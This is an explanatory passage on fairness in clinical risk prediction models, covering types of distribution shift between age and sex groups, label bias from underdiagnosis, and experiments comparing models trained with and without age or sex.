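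**Outcome shift** is the reverse case, in which the groups have the same mix of inputs but a given input carries a different risk in each group. The example of 2,000 people is a pure case, because half of each sex has a high marker and men have twice the risk at either marker level. Heart attacks in Tromsø, Norway, are close to a pure case. Albrektsen, Wilsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in the diabetes-related risk of incident myocardial infarction*, followed 42,907 residents, of whom about 4% of each sex reported diabetes. Among people aged 45 to 49 without diabetes, there were 25.5 first heart attacks per 10,000 person-years in men and 3.8 in women. A model that used only age and diabetes would give badly wrong risk estimates for both sexes.

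The inputs a model has determine whether a difference counts as outcome shift. In the same study, diabetes multiplied the rate of heart attacks by 2.26 in women and 1.84 in men, a difference that chance could explain. After the researchers adjusted for blood fats, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking, the figures were 1.72 and 1.67, so most of the apparent difference disappeared with more inputs. That may not always happen. *Sex differences in the association between diabetes and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies, found that the relative increase in cardiovascular deaths with diabetes was larger in women even after adjustment for several factors.

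**Label shift** means that the disease is more common in one group, but people with the disease have similar inputs whatever their group, and so do people without it. *Consistent Major Differences in Sex- and Age-Specific Diagnostic Performance* compared nine stool tests used to screen for bowel cancer. Across ages, these tests come close to label shift. Their sensitivity and specificity hardly varied with age, but the chance that a positive or negative result was correct did, probably because advanced growths become more common with age.

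**Presentation shift** means that the disease is equally common in every group but shows up differently. The stool tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in men than in women, which suggests that presentation differs by sex. The blood test for D-dimer, a fragment left when clots dissolve, is an example by age. Doctors use a low level to rule out a dangerous clot, but levels rise with age even in people without one. *Raising the D-dimer bar* (Fatah, Catella and colleagues, 2025) reviews a meta-analysis in which the standard cutoff had a specificity of 66.8% in patients under 50 and 14.7% in those over 80.

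A cutoff that rises with age from 50 increased specificity in the over-80s to 35.2%, while sensitivity stayed above 97% in every age group. Using age in the rule narrowed a gap between groups here, whereas in the example of 2,000 people, using a group attribute created one.

Neither test involves only one kind of shift between groups. For example, among patients with a suspected clot in the lung, the share who have one rises from 12% under age 40 to 44% over age 80. Pfohl and colleagues call combinations of shifts "complex shifts", and most differences by age or sex are probably of this kind.

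Knowing the type of shift is not enough to judge whether the difference is fair. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives an example in which doctors diagnose one group later, so the same disease looks more severe on that group's chest X-rays. This is presentation shift, like the rise of D-dimer with age, but unequal care could be the cause.

### What the best model guarantees

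Pfohl and colleagues derived which fairness criteria follow from each graph when the data represent the population. "No" in the table means the graph does not guarantee the criterion, which could still hold by coincidence.

| How the groups differ | Sufficiency, best blind model | Sufficiency, best aware model | Separation, best blind model | Separation, best aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
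| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complex shift | No | Yes | No | No |

The best aware model always satisfies sufficiency because its predictions are the true risks within each group. The best blind model is guaranteed to do so only under covariate shift, where it makes the same predictions as the aware model.

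Separation follows only under label shift, and only for a blind model, which does not take group membership as an input. Under label shift, people with the disease have the same distribution of inputs in every group, so any score calculated from those inputs alone also has the same distribution in every group, even if the model is useless.

Adding the attribute breaks separation. In one of the paper's simulations, half of one group and a tenth of the other have the disease. Some test results are equally likely in sick and healthy people, so they leave the risk at 50% in the first group and 10% in the second. The best aware model predicts these risks. With groups of equal size, the best blind model predicts 30% for everyone with such a result, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Yet only the blind model satisfies separation.

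No setting guarantees equal average performance, whether or not the model uses the attribute as an input. An example of covariate shift shows why. Suppose 12% of tall people and 4% of short people develop atrial fibrillation, whatever their sex. A model predicts exactly these risks, and doctors monitor everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, which means everyone who is tall.

| Group | Tall people (cases) | Short people (cases) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
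|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 800 (96) | 200 (8) | 92% | 21% |
| 1,000 women | 200 (24) | 800 (32) | 43% | 81% |

The model detects 92% of the cases in men and 43% of those in women. Its predictions are still right for both sexes, and adding sex as an input would not change them. The gap arises because short people are at low risk and most women are short, so most of the cases in women occur among people at low risk. A performance gap therefore does not show that a model misestimates anyone's risk.

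The same caution applies to diagnosis. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that a disease that presents differently in different groups need not be equally predictable in all of them, so performance gaps alone are unlikely to be a meaningful measure of bias. In the Boston audit, the AUC fell with age although average predictions stayed accurate. A good model with age as an input could produce that pattern under any of these types of shift.

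### Controlled evaluation

To separate such differences from others, Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing each group with a version of the whole population that has the same mix of people. The atrial fibrillation example shows the steps:

1. Choose a control variable V, which can be the inputs X, the outcome Y or the model's score R. Here it is height, the only input.
2. Give each person in the whole population a weight equal to the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to the group. Of the 1,000 tall people 200 are women, so each tall person gets a weight of 0.2, and each short person gets 0.8.
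3. Calculate performance in the weighted population. The tall people now count as 200 people with 24 cases and the short people as 800 with 32 cases, so sensitivity is 24/56, or 43%.
4. Subtract this from the group's actual performance. Women's sensitivity is also 43%, so the difference is zero, and height accounts for the whole gap.

With many inputs, a second model has to estimate the weights. Each weight is a probability, so none can exceed 1. Some other weighting methods divide by a probability, so a few unusual patients can dominate the result. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), on which Pfohl and colleagues build, avoids this problem by comparing two groups only where their inputs overlap. In the simulations, both methods gave largely similar results.

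Each control variable tests a different hypothesis.

| Control variable | Hypothesis | When the gap should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs X, with a blind model | People with the same inputs have the same risk in every group, so the attribute adds no information | Covariate shift |
| Outcome Y | The model satisfies separation | Label shift, with any blind model |
| Score R | The model satisfies sufficiency | Always for the best aware model; under covariate shift for the best blind model |

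In the example of 2,000 people, controlling for the marker reveals a performance gap in the blind model. Both sexes have the same mix of marker levels, so the weighted population looks like the original one. Of everyone the model flags, 22.5% have the disease, but of the women it flags, only 15% do. This 7.5-percentage-point gap shows that the marker does not account for all of the difference in risk between women and men.

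Comparing sensitivity would not have revealed it, because sensitivity is 75% both for women and for the weighted population. A difference larger than sampling noise on any measure is evidence against the hypothesis, but finding no difference on one measure does not confirm it.

#### How a bad model can pass

Suppose the atrial fibrillation model's two predictions were swapped, with 4% for tall people and 12% for short people. Doctors would then monitor only short people. Sensitivity would be 57% for women (32/56) and 57% in the population weighted by height, so the difference would again be zero, although every prediction would be wrong. Any model blind to sex would pass this test here, because a tall man and a tall woman get the same prediction and have the same risk.

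However, controlling for the score can hide inaccurate predictions. In the example of 2,000 people, the aware model gives no man the same score as any woman, so the population weighted to match the women consists only of those women. The difference between the two groups would be zero even if the women's predictions were far from their true risks.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that controlled evaluation cannot always distinguish a poorly fitted model from one whose performance differs across groups for unavoidable reasons, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary subgroup evaluation. Controlled evaluation also requires a judgement about why inputs differ between groups, because weighting by inputs removes the effect of those differences, including differences that result from unequal care.

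### When the inputs reveal the group

The best blind model behaves like the best aware model if the other inputs already reveal a patient's group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) uses the term "subgroup separability" for how easily the group can be identified from the inputs. If a record makes it almost certain that the patient is a woman, nearly all the weight in the equation for E[Y | X] falls on the risk for women. Leaving sex out then changes little, and the best blind model very nearly satisfies sufficiency whatever the type of shift.

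Separability varies widely between kinds of data. Jones and colleagues measured it as the AUC of a classifier trained to predict the group. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a quarter of the diseased images in one group as healthy before training, for each of eleven combinations of data set and attribute.

Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on correctly labelled images. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The theory also predicts that when the groups are hard to tell apart, any damage spreads evenly across them, so comparing the groups will not reveal it.

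### Patients missing from the data

The guarantees change if some kinds of patient are more likely than others to enter the data. Pfohl and colleagues studied models trained on such a selected sample and then used in the full population. If selection depends only on the inputs or the group, the best aware model still predicts the correct risks. For example, data from a registry that under-represents women over 80 can still be used to estimate how risk relates to the inputs among those it includes, provided it includes enough of them.

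Selection that depends on the outcome is more harmful. In one simulation, 80% of cases and 40% of non-cases entered the data. Among people with a true risk of 20%, the rate observed in the data is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32), or 33%. The aware model overestimates the risk, but by the same amount in both groups, so it still satisfies sufficiency.

In another simulation, the data included 80% of non-cases in both groups, but only 50% of cases in one group and 25% in the other. Among people with a true risk of 20%, the observed rates were therefore 13.5% and 7.2%. If the second group were women, the aware model would predict about half as much risk for them as for men with the same true risk. Its predictions would still appear well calibrated for both sexes in a subgroup evaluation on data selected in the same way, much as they would if the recorded outcomes were wrong.

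Leaving the attribute out of the model does not reliably solve this problem. When selection depends on both outcome and group, neither the model with the attribute nor the blind model without it is guaranteed to satisfy sufficiency in the full population. Under label shift, the blind model is guaranteed to satisfy separation only if selection does not depend on the group.

### Evidence from simulations and real data

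To check the theory, Pfohl and colleagues simulated the four simple types of shift, complex shifts in both causal directions, and a case in which the input nearly reveals the group. Each simulation had two groups, one input and 70,000 people, 50,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. The models were boosted decision trees, trained without the group attribute, with it, or separately for each group.

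Awareness improved log loss, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to what actually happened, both overall and within groups. As the theory predicts, the exceptions were under covariate shift and when the input nearly revealed the group. Net benefit improved along with log loss, and the AUC never fell. Sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell.

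In every simulation without selection, the aware models were calibrated within both groups, while the blind models were calibrated within both only in the same two cases. Controlled evaluation also gave largely the predicted results.

The simulated differences were large, however. Under outcome shift, a higher value of the input raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other, and under presentation shift, the disease had opposite effects on the input in the two groups. Few differences between women and men are so extreme, so the simulations support the theory but do not show how much including age or sex would improve a clinical model.

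The paper's only real data come from US census surveys in California, which the researchers divided into six groups by race and ethnicity. The data are not clinical, and the groups were not split by age or sex. The two tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a person had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps in performance between groups. For income, the improvement was smaller and the other inputs explained more of the gaps.

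The income data also show that giving a model an attribute as an input does not guarantee good predictions for a small group. Native American and Pacific Islander residents, combined into one group, made up only 8,910 of the roughly 950,000 people. The blind model violated sufficiency for this group. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix the problem, but training a separate model for the group reduced it. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fit the group poorly because the group was such a small share of the data.

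Comparisons of clinical data between places, instead of between age groups or sexes, offer an indirect test. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) predicts that a prognostic model moved to a clinic with different patients will stay calibrated while its AUC changes, and that a diagnostic model will keep its AUC but lose calibration. The prognostic case corresponds to covariate shift and the diagnostic case to label shift, with clinics in place of groups.

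Van Amsterdam checked the prediction about AUC against 1,170 validations of 342 heart-disease models. The change in AUC from the original study to later validations had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. The direction fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations covered diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration. Van Amsterdam also notes that real diagnostic models rarely fit the pure case, because many include inputs such as age that help cause the disease rather than result from it.

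## When the recorded outcome or the inputs are wrong for one group

The example of 2,000 people assumed that doctors record every case. Suppose instead that women have the same true risks as men, 30% with a high marker and 10% with a low one, but doctors miss half of the cases in women. The records still show 75 cases among the 500 women with a high marker and 25 among the 500 with a low one. These are the same counts as before, so training produces the same two models and an audit against the records gives the same results.

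| | If the records are complete | If doctors miss half of women's cases |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of women with a high marker | 15% | 30% |
| Aware model's prediction for them | 15% | 15% |
| Blind model's prediction for them | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Aware model's O:E ratio for women, recorded cases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aware model's O:E ratio for women, true cases | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Blind model's O:E ratio for women, recorded cases | 0.67 | 0.67 |
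| Blind model's O:E ratio for women, true cases | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Net benefit of flagging women with a high marker at a 20% threshold, per 1,000 women | −31 | +63 |

In the second column, the aware model appears perfectly calibrated for women but predicts only half their true risk. At the 20% threshold it flags no women, so 150 women with a high marker and the disease go untreated. The blind model flags all 150. It also underestimates risk, but equally for both sexes. Among people with a predicted risk of 22.5%, 30% of women and 30% of men have the disease. The blind model therefore satisfies sufficiency on the true outcome, but it fails the audit while the aware model passes.

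Comparing sensitivity between groups flags a possible problem with the aware model, but it also does so when the records are complete and the model is right.

Analyzing the marker, sex and recorded diagnoses cannot show which column is true, because the counts are identical. An auditor can still calculate how large the error would have to be to matter. If doctors record a share r of women's cases, the true risk for women with a high marker is 15%/r, which exceeds 20% when r is below 75%. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops methods for this kind of sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a fairness result could shift under a given amount of bias.

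### How cases go missing

Half of women's cases could disappear from the records without any doctor making a wrong diagnosis. Developers often label patients who have no test result as negative, as Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out. A group that doctors test less often then appears healthier than it is. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) writes this as

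recorded outcome = true outcome × tested

where each term is 1 or 0. If doctors tested every man and a random half of the women, they would produce exactly the records in the example.

A developer could instead train only on patients who had the test. This gives the true risk of 30% if doctors choose whom to test at random or based only on information the model also has. But doctors also notice things that aren't in the record. If they test the women who look ill, the tested women will be sicker than untested women with the same inputs, and the model will overestimate risk for women in general.

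### Missed diagnoses by sex and age

Missing diagnoses of chronic kidney disease are relatively easy to find, because laboratory results can reveal cases that no doctor has recorded. In China, *Characteristics of patients with undiagnosed stage 3 chronic kidney disease* found that 77.0% of women and 67.3% of men with moderate disease had no diagnosis. The undiagnosed share was 48.5% among patients under 45 and 77.1% among those aged 75 and over. In Germany, *The Underdiagnosis of Chronic Kidney Disease* examined 113,996 patients with laboratory signs of the disease and found that 53.3% of men and 42.7% of women had a recorded diagnosis, with little difference by age.

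Other studies found no such gap by sex, or none by age. Among British patients with type 2 diabetes, *Diagnosis codes underestimate chronic kidney disease incidence compared with eGFR-based evidence* found that 54.6% of those who met the laboratory criteria had no diagnosis code. The odds of having a code fell by about a quarter with each ten years of age but did not clearly differ by sex. *Are there lost opportunities in chronic kidney disease?* followed 99,382 patients and found that only a third received a diagnosis within five years, largely regardless of age.

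The Chinese and German percentages do not account for disease severity. In China, doctors missed milder cases more often than advanced ones, so women may have gone undiagnosed partly because their disease was milder. The laboratory criterion is not neutral either, because the usual formulas for estimating kidney function from a blood test include age and sex.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that doctors recorded women's cases 70% as often as men's in China and 80% as often in Germany. If men's records in the example are complete, the true risk for women with a high marker would be 21% at the Chinese rate, just above the treatment threshold, or 19% at the German rate, just below it.

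The evidence on heart disease points more consistently towards missed or late diagnosis in women. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* used American survey data from 2001 to 2020 to find people who had symptoms of angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, but reported no diagnosis. After adjustment for age, race, smoking and other factors, the odds of a missed diagnosis were 2.61 times as high in women as in men (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 3.94). Symptoms alone do not prove heart disease, so some of the women counted as undiagnosed may not have had it.

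*Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* asked surgeons to work through the case of a patient who had a heart attack after an operation. Of the surgeons given the male patient, 45.1% named heart attack as their first diagnosis, compared with 21.7% of those given the female patient. By the end of the survey, most had reached the diagnosis (85.7% for the male patient and 80.4% for the female patient). A delay like this would make labels taken from the first assessment less accurate for women, but might not affect labels taken at discharge.

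Doctors are more likely to miss a stroke in younger patients. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014) linked records from nine American states to find people whom an emergency department had sent home shortly before a hospital admitted them for stroke. According to Potts, in *Emergency Departments Often Miss Stroke Diagnosis*, the odds of a missed stroke were 25% lower for men than for women, and 81% lower for people aged 75 and over than for those aged 18 to 44. *Potentially missed diagnosis of ischemic stroke* also found more missed cases among younger patients, but the proportion of women was similar in missed and detected cases. An auditor therefore cannot assume that label bias always works against older people or always against women.

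These studies document doctors' errors but do not show that models learned them. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* comes closer to showing this. It found that models more often wrongly classified women and younger patients as healthy, although in one of the data sets the worst affected were men and patients over 80. But software had extracted the labels from radiology reports, and its accuracy in different subgroups was unknown. The study also measured underdiagnosis as disagreement with those labels, so a model that reproduced the radiologists' omissions exactly would show none.

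Jones and colleagues deliberately mislabelled images of one group and showed that models can learn such errors when the group can be identified from the images. Nobody appears to have shown the same for a real diagnostic gap by age or sex, by training a model on ordinary records and checking it against more accurate diagnoses.

### What passing on the records implies

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows what a model's result on a recorded outcome, called a proxy, implies about the true outcome. A recorded diagnosis is usually an effect of the disease. This kind of proxy is unbiased if it depends only on whether a person has the disease, and biased if it also depends on the person's group. The proxy is biased in the second version of the example, where doctors record every case in men but only half of those in women.

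A proxy can also be a cause of the true outcome, as when developers use high blood pressure to stand in for later strokes. The proxy is then unbiased if people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of stroke in every group.

| Proxy | If the model satisfies sufficiency on the proxy | If it violates sufficiency on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the true outcome, unbiased | It satisfies it on the true outcome, under further assumptions | It violates it on the true outcome |
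| Cause of the true outcome, unbiased | It satisfies it on the true outcome | It violates it on the true outcome, under further assumptions |
| Either kind, biased | It violates it on the true outcome, under further assumptions | No conclusion |

The further assumptions mainly rule out coincidences in which two differences between the groups cancel out, and proxies too noisy to reveal a real difference. The last row matters most for clinical audits. If a model passes on a biased label, that is a bad sign, but if it fails, the result is uninformative. The blind model in the example fails sufficiency on the recorded outcomes and satisfies it on the true ones, but if doctors recorded 75% of women's cases, it would fail on both.

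Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, reached a similar result with a different method. They assumed that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true outcome and the group. If that chance is the same in every group, a model that satisfies sufficiency on the labels also satisfies it on the true outcome. If the chance differs between groups, equal calibration on the labels generally means unequal calibration on the true outcome.

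Correcting the labels is easy once the error rates are known. Let s be the share of a group's true cases that doctors record and f the share of healthy people whom they wrongly record as cases. A true risk p then produces a recorded risk q:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For women with a high marker, q is 15%, s is 50% and f is zero, which gives 30%. Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It uses each person's group to correct for the errors, but the trained model does not need the group as an input to make predictions. The method usually reduced the differences in calibration, though none of the eight data sets was clinical. It needs s and f for each group, which in general cannot be estimated without outside information or further assumptions. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes hidden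 Markov models, which treat the true disease as an unseen state behind the recorded diagnoses.

#### Medical costs as a proxy for need

The clearest demonstration that adding a group attribute can make matters worse comes from a study of race. Mhasawade and colleagues used synthetic data modelled on records from an American programme that offered extra care to patients with complex needs, choosing them by predicted medical costs. In the original data, Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care.

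A model without race as an input violated sufficiency on both available outcomes, costs and chronic conditions. At the 55th percentile of predicted risk, where the programme began to consider enrolment, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race removed the gap in costs but widened the gap in chronic conditions. An auditor who looked only at costs would have concluded that adding race had solved the problem.

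The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need because it includes only the conditions doctors have diagnosed. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the one in the data. The same thing would happen to women or older patients wherever spending or diagnosis falls short of need, but this experiment did not test age or sex.

### When leaving the attribute out is more accurate

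Leaving out an input can also make predictions of the true outcome more accurate when a model is trained on a proxy. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) compared two models trained to predict a proxy as well as possible, one using inputs X and Z and the other using only X. They proved that the model using only X has the lower mean squared error on the true outcome if, among people with the same X, the larger model's predictions are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with that outcome.

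In the second version of the example, X is the marker and Z is sex. At a given marker level, sex predicts a recorded diagnosis but not the disease itself, so the correlation is zero and the blind model is more accurate. Its mean squared error against the true risks is 0.0031, compared with 0.0063 for the aware model. If the records are complete, the blind model's error is again 0.0031 and the aware model's is zero.

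The two models are equally accurate on this measure when doctors record two-thirds of women's cases. The relative recording rates for kidney disease in China and Germany, 70% and 80%, are both higher, so a gap of either size would not make the blind model more accurate overall in this example. A gap as large as China's would, however, make the aware model miss women who should be treated.

The case for leaving sex out of the model is stronger when past diagnoses are among the inputs. Suppose women and men are equally ill but doctors miss more disease in women. A woman with one recorded heart problem has then probably had more unrecorded ones than a man with the same record, so her true risk of another is higher. Her chance of a recorded diagnosis may still be lower. If so, including sex would lower her predicted risk when it should raise it, and leaving sex out would help.

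Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on the synthetic cost data. A model with 128 inputs describing current health found more patients with at least three chronic conditions than one with 150 inputs, however many places the programme had. But the smaller model left out race and past costs as well as age and sex, so the comparison does not show whether dropping age or sex helped. They also proved that if label errors are independent of the inputs, more information never makes the best model worse. The argument for exclusion therefore depends on errors that differ systematically between patients.

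### When an input is less reliable in one group

Errors in an input can reverse the argument. Suppose women and men again have true risks of 30% and 10%, and doctors now record every case, but the marker test reads low in half of the women whose marker is actually high.

| Test reading | People | Cases | Observed risk | Aware model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high | 500 | 150 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
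| Men, low | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Women, high | 250 | 75 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Women, low | 750 | 125 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 14% |

A low reading is less reassuring in a woman, because a third of women with a low reading actually have a high marker. The aware model takes this into account, while the blind model underestimates the risk of women with a low reading and overestimates that of men. At a threshold of 15%, the blind model would miss all 125 cases among women with a low reading. The aware model still cannot identify which of these women have a high marker, so it gives 16.7% to the 250 whose true risk is 30%.

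Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this argument on race, using family history of bowel cancer as the input. They studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States who had never had bowel cancer, 69% of them Black and 31% white. Black participants reported a family history less often (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often did not know whether they had one (7.2% against 4.4%), although they had slightly more cancer over the next ten years.

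The researchers fitted two logistic regressions to predict cancer within ten years. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and lifestyle. The second, race-aware model also included race and allowed the effect of family history to differ between Black and white participants. In the race-blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the race-aware model, it multiplied them by 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants, so it barely affected predictions for the group in which it was not predictive.

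| | Race-blind model | Race-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, all participants | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half at highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Adding race improved calibration for both groups but barely changed the AUC within each. In practice, it mainly changes who would count as high risk and might be offered screening.

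Unreliable family histories probably account for only part of this. Among people who reported no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. If 5% of these Black participants actually had a family history that raised their risk by a factor of 1.8, the group's average risk would be only 4% higher. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. The same 5% would reduce the apparent effect of a reported family history from 1.80 to about 1.73, not to 1.02. Other kinds of misreporting may have contributed, and so may chance or a real difference in how well family history predicts cancer.

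The study also depends on a reliable outcome measure. Zink and colleagues identified cancers from state registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and their results held under other definitions of the outcome. They warn that adjusting for race may not help when a model learns to predict a biased label. In many hospital models, both the inputs and the outcome are flawed, because the same undertesting leaves past diagnoses out of the inputs and future ones out of the outcome.

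There appears to be no study of the same design for age or sex. The closest parallels are accurate measurements that mean different things in different groups, such as D-dimer in older patients, or creatinine, which understates kidney disease in women because they tend to have less muscle. A model can use age or sex to adjust for these differences, much as it would adjust for an unreliable measurement.

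### Checks that do not rely on the doubtful label

An auditor can begin by finding out how the label was produced. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recommends asking who was tested and referred, which settings used confirmatory tests, and which groups were more likely to have missing or wrongly coded records. The answers may show that one group had fewer chances to be diagnosed, but not how many cases are missing.

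Chart review can measure how many cases are missing from the records. Clinicians reread a random sample of patient records, including those of people recorded as healthy, without seeing the model's predictions. In the example, 425 women with a high marker have no disease recorded. If doctors missed half of women's cases, 75 of the 425 are ill, and a review of 100 of these women's charts would find about 18 of them. If the records are complete, it would find none. Even a small review could therefore distinguish the two versions of the example, if the charts contain the evidence. Where doctors never ordered a test, the only remedy is to test a random sample of patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset, which can guide the choice of inputs even if it is too small to train a model.

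A second outcome can reveal errors in the first if the same bias affects it less. Suppose one in ten people with the disease dies of it within five years, whatever their sex and whether or not they have a diagnosis. Of the 500 women with a high marker, seven or eight would die of the disease in that time if the records are complete, and 15 if doctors missed half of the cases. In reality, women without a diagnosis might die more often because they go untreated, which would widen the difference.

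*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) tried this with a model that predicts whether an X-ray is normal, comparing its predictions with deaths and length of stay. Among patients with the same predicted probability of a normal X-ray, mortality differed somewhat by age. The comparison assumes that patients with equally healthy X-rays have the same mortality in every group, which is implausible for age because older people die more often of conditions that do not appear on a chest X-ray. Death from a specific cause would be a better outcome to compare against than death from any cause.

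Mhasawade and colleagues' method needs at least one unbiased second outcome, and they do not settle whether biased labels can be identified without one. In their simulations, the violation of sufficiency was smaller when the second outcome was noisier. The gap in the disease itself may therefore be larger than the gap on a crude measure such as length of stay.

**Later confirmed diagnoses** can reveal missed cases of diseases that eventually become obvious, as in the stroke study that linked emergency visits to later admissions. The result depends heavily on which earlier visits count as errors. That study classed 12.7% of stroke admissions as potentially missed earlier, but only 1.2% as probably missed. The method also overlooks people who recover or die without a diagnosis, and if doctors miss a woman's second heart attack as they missed her first, the later records will contain the same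 error.

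## Experiments that train models with and without age, sex or other attributes

Evaluating a single model by subgroup can show that it makes more errors for women than for men, but not whether women would fare better if the model ignored sex. To find out, developers can train the same type of model on the same patients with and without the attribute, then compare the two versions within each group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, did this on several clinical datasets and proposed two conditions that a model using such attributes should meet.

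### Two conditions for using an attribute

Both conditions must hold for every group g, where a group can be a combination such as women over 60:

1. error of the aware model in group g ≤ error of the blind model in group g
2. error of the aware model when members of g report g ≤ its error when they report any other group

The first condition is that no group gets worse predictions than it would from a model trained without the attribute. The second is that no group would get better predictions by misreporting the attribute. An auditor can check the second condition by changing sex to male in the women's records, running the model again and comparing the errors. Suriyakumar and colleagues reason that people who disclose personal details to a model should get more accurate predictions in return. Otherwise, they have reason to withhold the details or lie.

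In the example of 2,000 people, the aware model meets both conditions if the records are complete and the auditor uses the Brier score, where lower is better. Women score 0.0875 with the aware model, 0.0906 with the blind model, and 0.1000 with the aware model if they report being male. The corresponding scores for men are 0.150, 0.153 and 0.163. But the same model fails both conditions if the auditor uses sensitivity at the 20% threshold, because women's sensitivity is 0% with the aware model and 75% with the blind model or if they report being male. The paired comparison therefore has the same weaknesses as the measure it uses. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend the error rate for yes-or-no predictions and a measure of calibration for risk estimates.

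### A sleep apnea model that got worse for older women

Their main example is a logistic regression that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The blind model left out age and sex. The aware model added one term for sex and one for each age group. The table shows both models' errors on the patients used to train them.

| Group | Patients | Error, blind model | Error, aware model |
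|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex as inputs reduced the overall error by one percentage point but raised the error among women over 60 and men under 30. An audit of only the model with these inputs would have missed this. That model's error rate for women over 60 was 21.9%, which is lower than for either younger group of women and looks high only in comparison with the 19.3% from the model without age and sex.

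These differences involve few people. There were about three more errors among the older women and one or two more among the young men, but about ten fewer overall. On patients held back from training, the aware model's overall error was a percentage point higher than the blind model's. No group's error fell, and the largest increase for any group was 9.6 points.

#### How more information can raise a group's error

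Extra information can make predictions worse for a group, even in the data used for fitting, because training minimises the total error and a simple model may be unable to fit every group well at once. Statisticians call this limitation misspecification. Suriyakumar and colleagues constructed an example with four groups and only age and sex as inputs.

| Group | With disease | Without disease | Blind model predicts | Aware model predicts | Errors, blind | Errors, aware |
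|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | No disease | Disease | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | No disease | Disease | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | 0 | No disease | Disease | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 0 | 27 | No disease | No disease | 0 | 0 |

The blind model has no input that distinguishes the patients, so it predicts the more common outcome for everyone and makes 50 errors. The aware model is linear, so it adds one amount for being young and another for being female. Young men and old women are both ill more often than old men, so both amounts must be positive. Young women then receive both additions and the highest score, although none of them has the disease. No choice of the two amounts gets all four groups right. At best, the aware model makes 24 errors, all of them on young women, the smallest group.

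Checking calibration separately by age and by sex would not reveal the problem. A logistic regression with one term for each attribute, fitted to these 101 people, predicts a risk between 47% and 53% for all four combinations of age and sex. Its predicted and observed numbers of cases still match exactly for women, men, the young and the old, because the fitting equations require this. Only checking calibration within each combination shows that the predictions are nearly worthless.

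In this example, adding a separate term for each combination of age and sex fixes the problem. More generally, Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that including group attributes does not worsen performance for any group in the training data if the model is flexible enough to do as well in each group as a model fitted to that group alone.

The choice of inputs can also distribute the gains unevenly. In another constructed example, developers can include only one of two tests. With the first test, adding the group attribute cuts errors from 40 to 25, and only group B benefits. With the second, it cuts errors from 40 to 30, and only group A benefits. Developers who go by overall error will choose the first test, and members of group A will have disclosed their identity without benefiting.

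### Results on six clinical datasets

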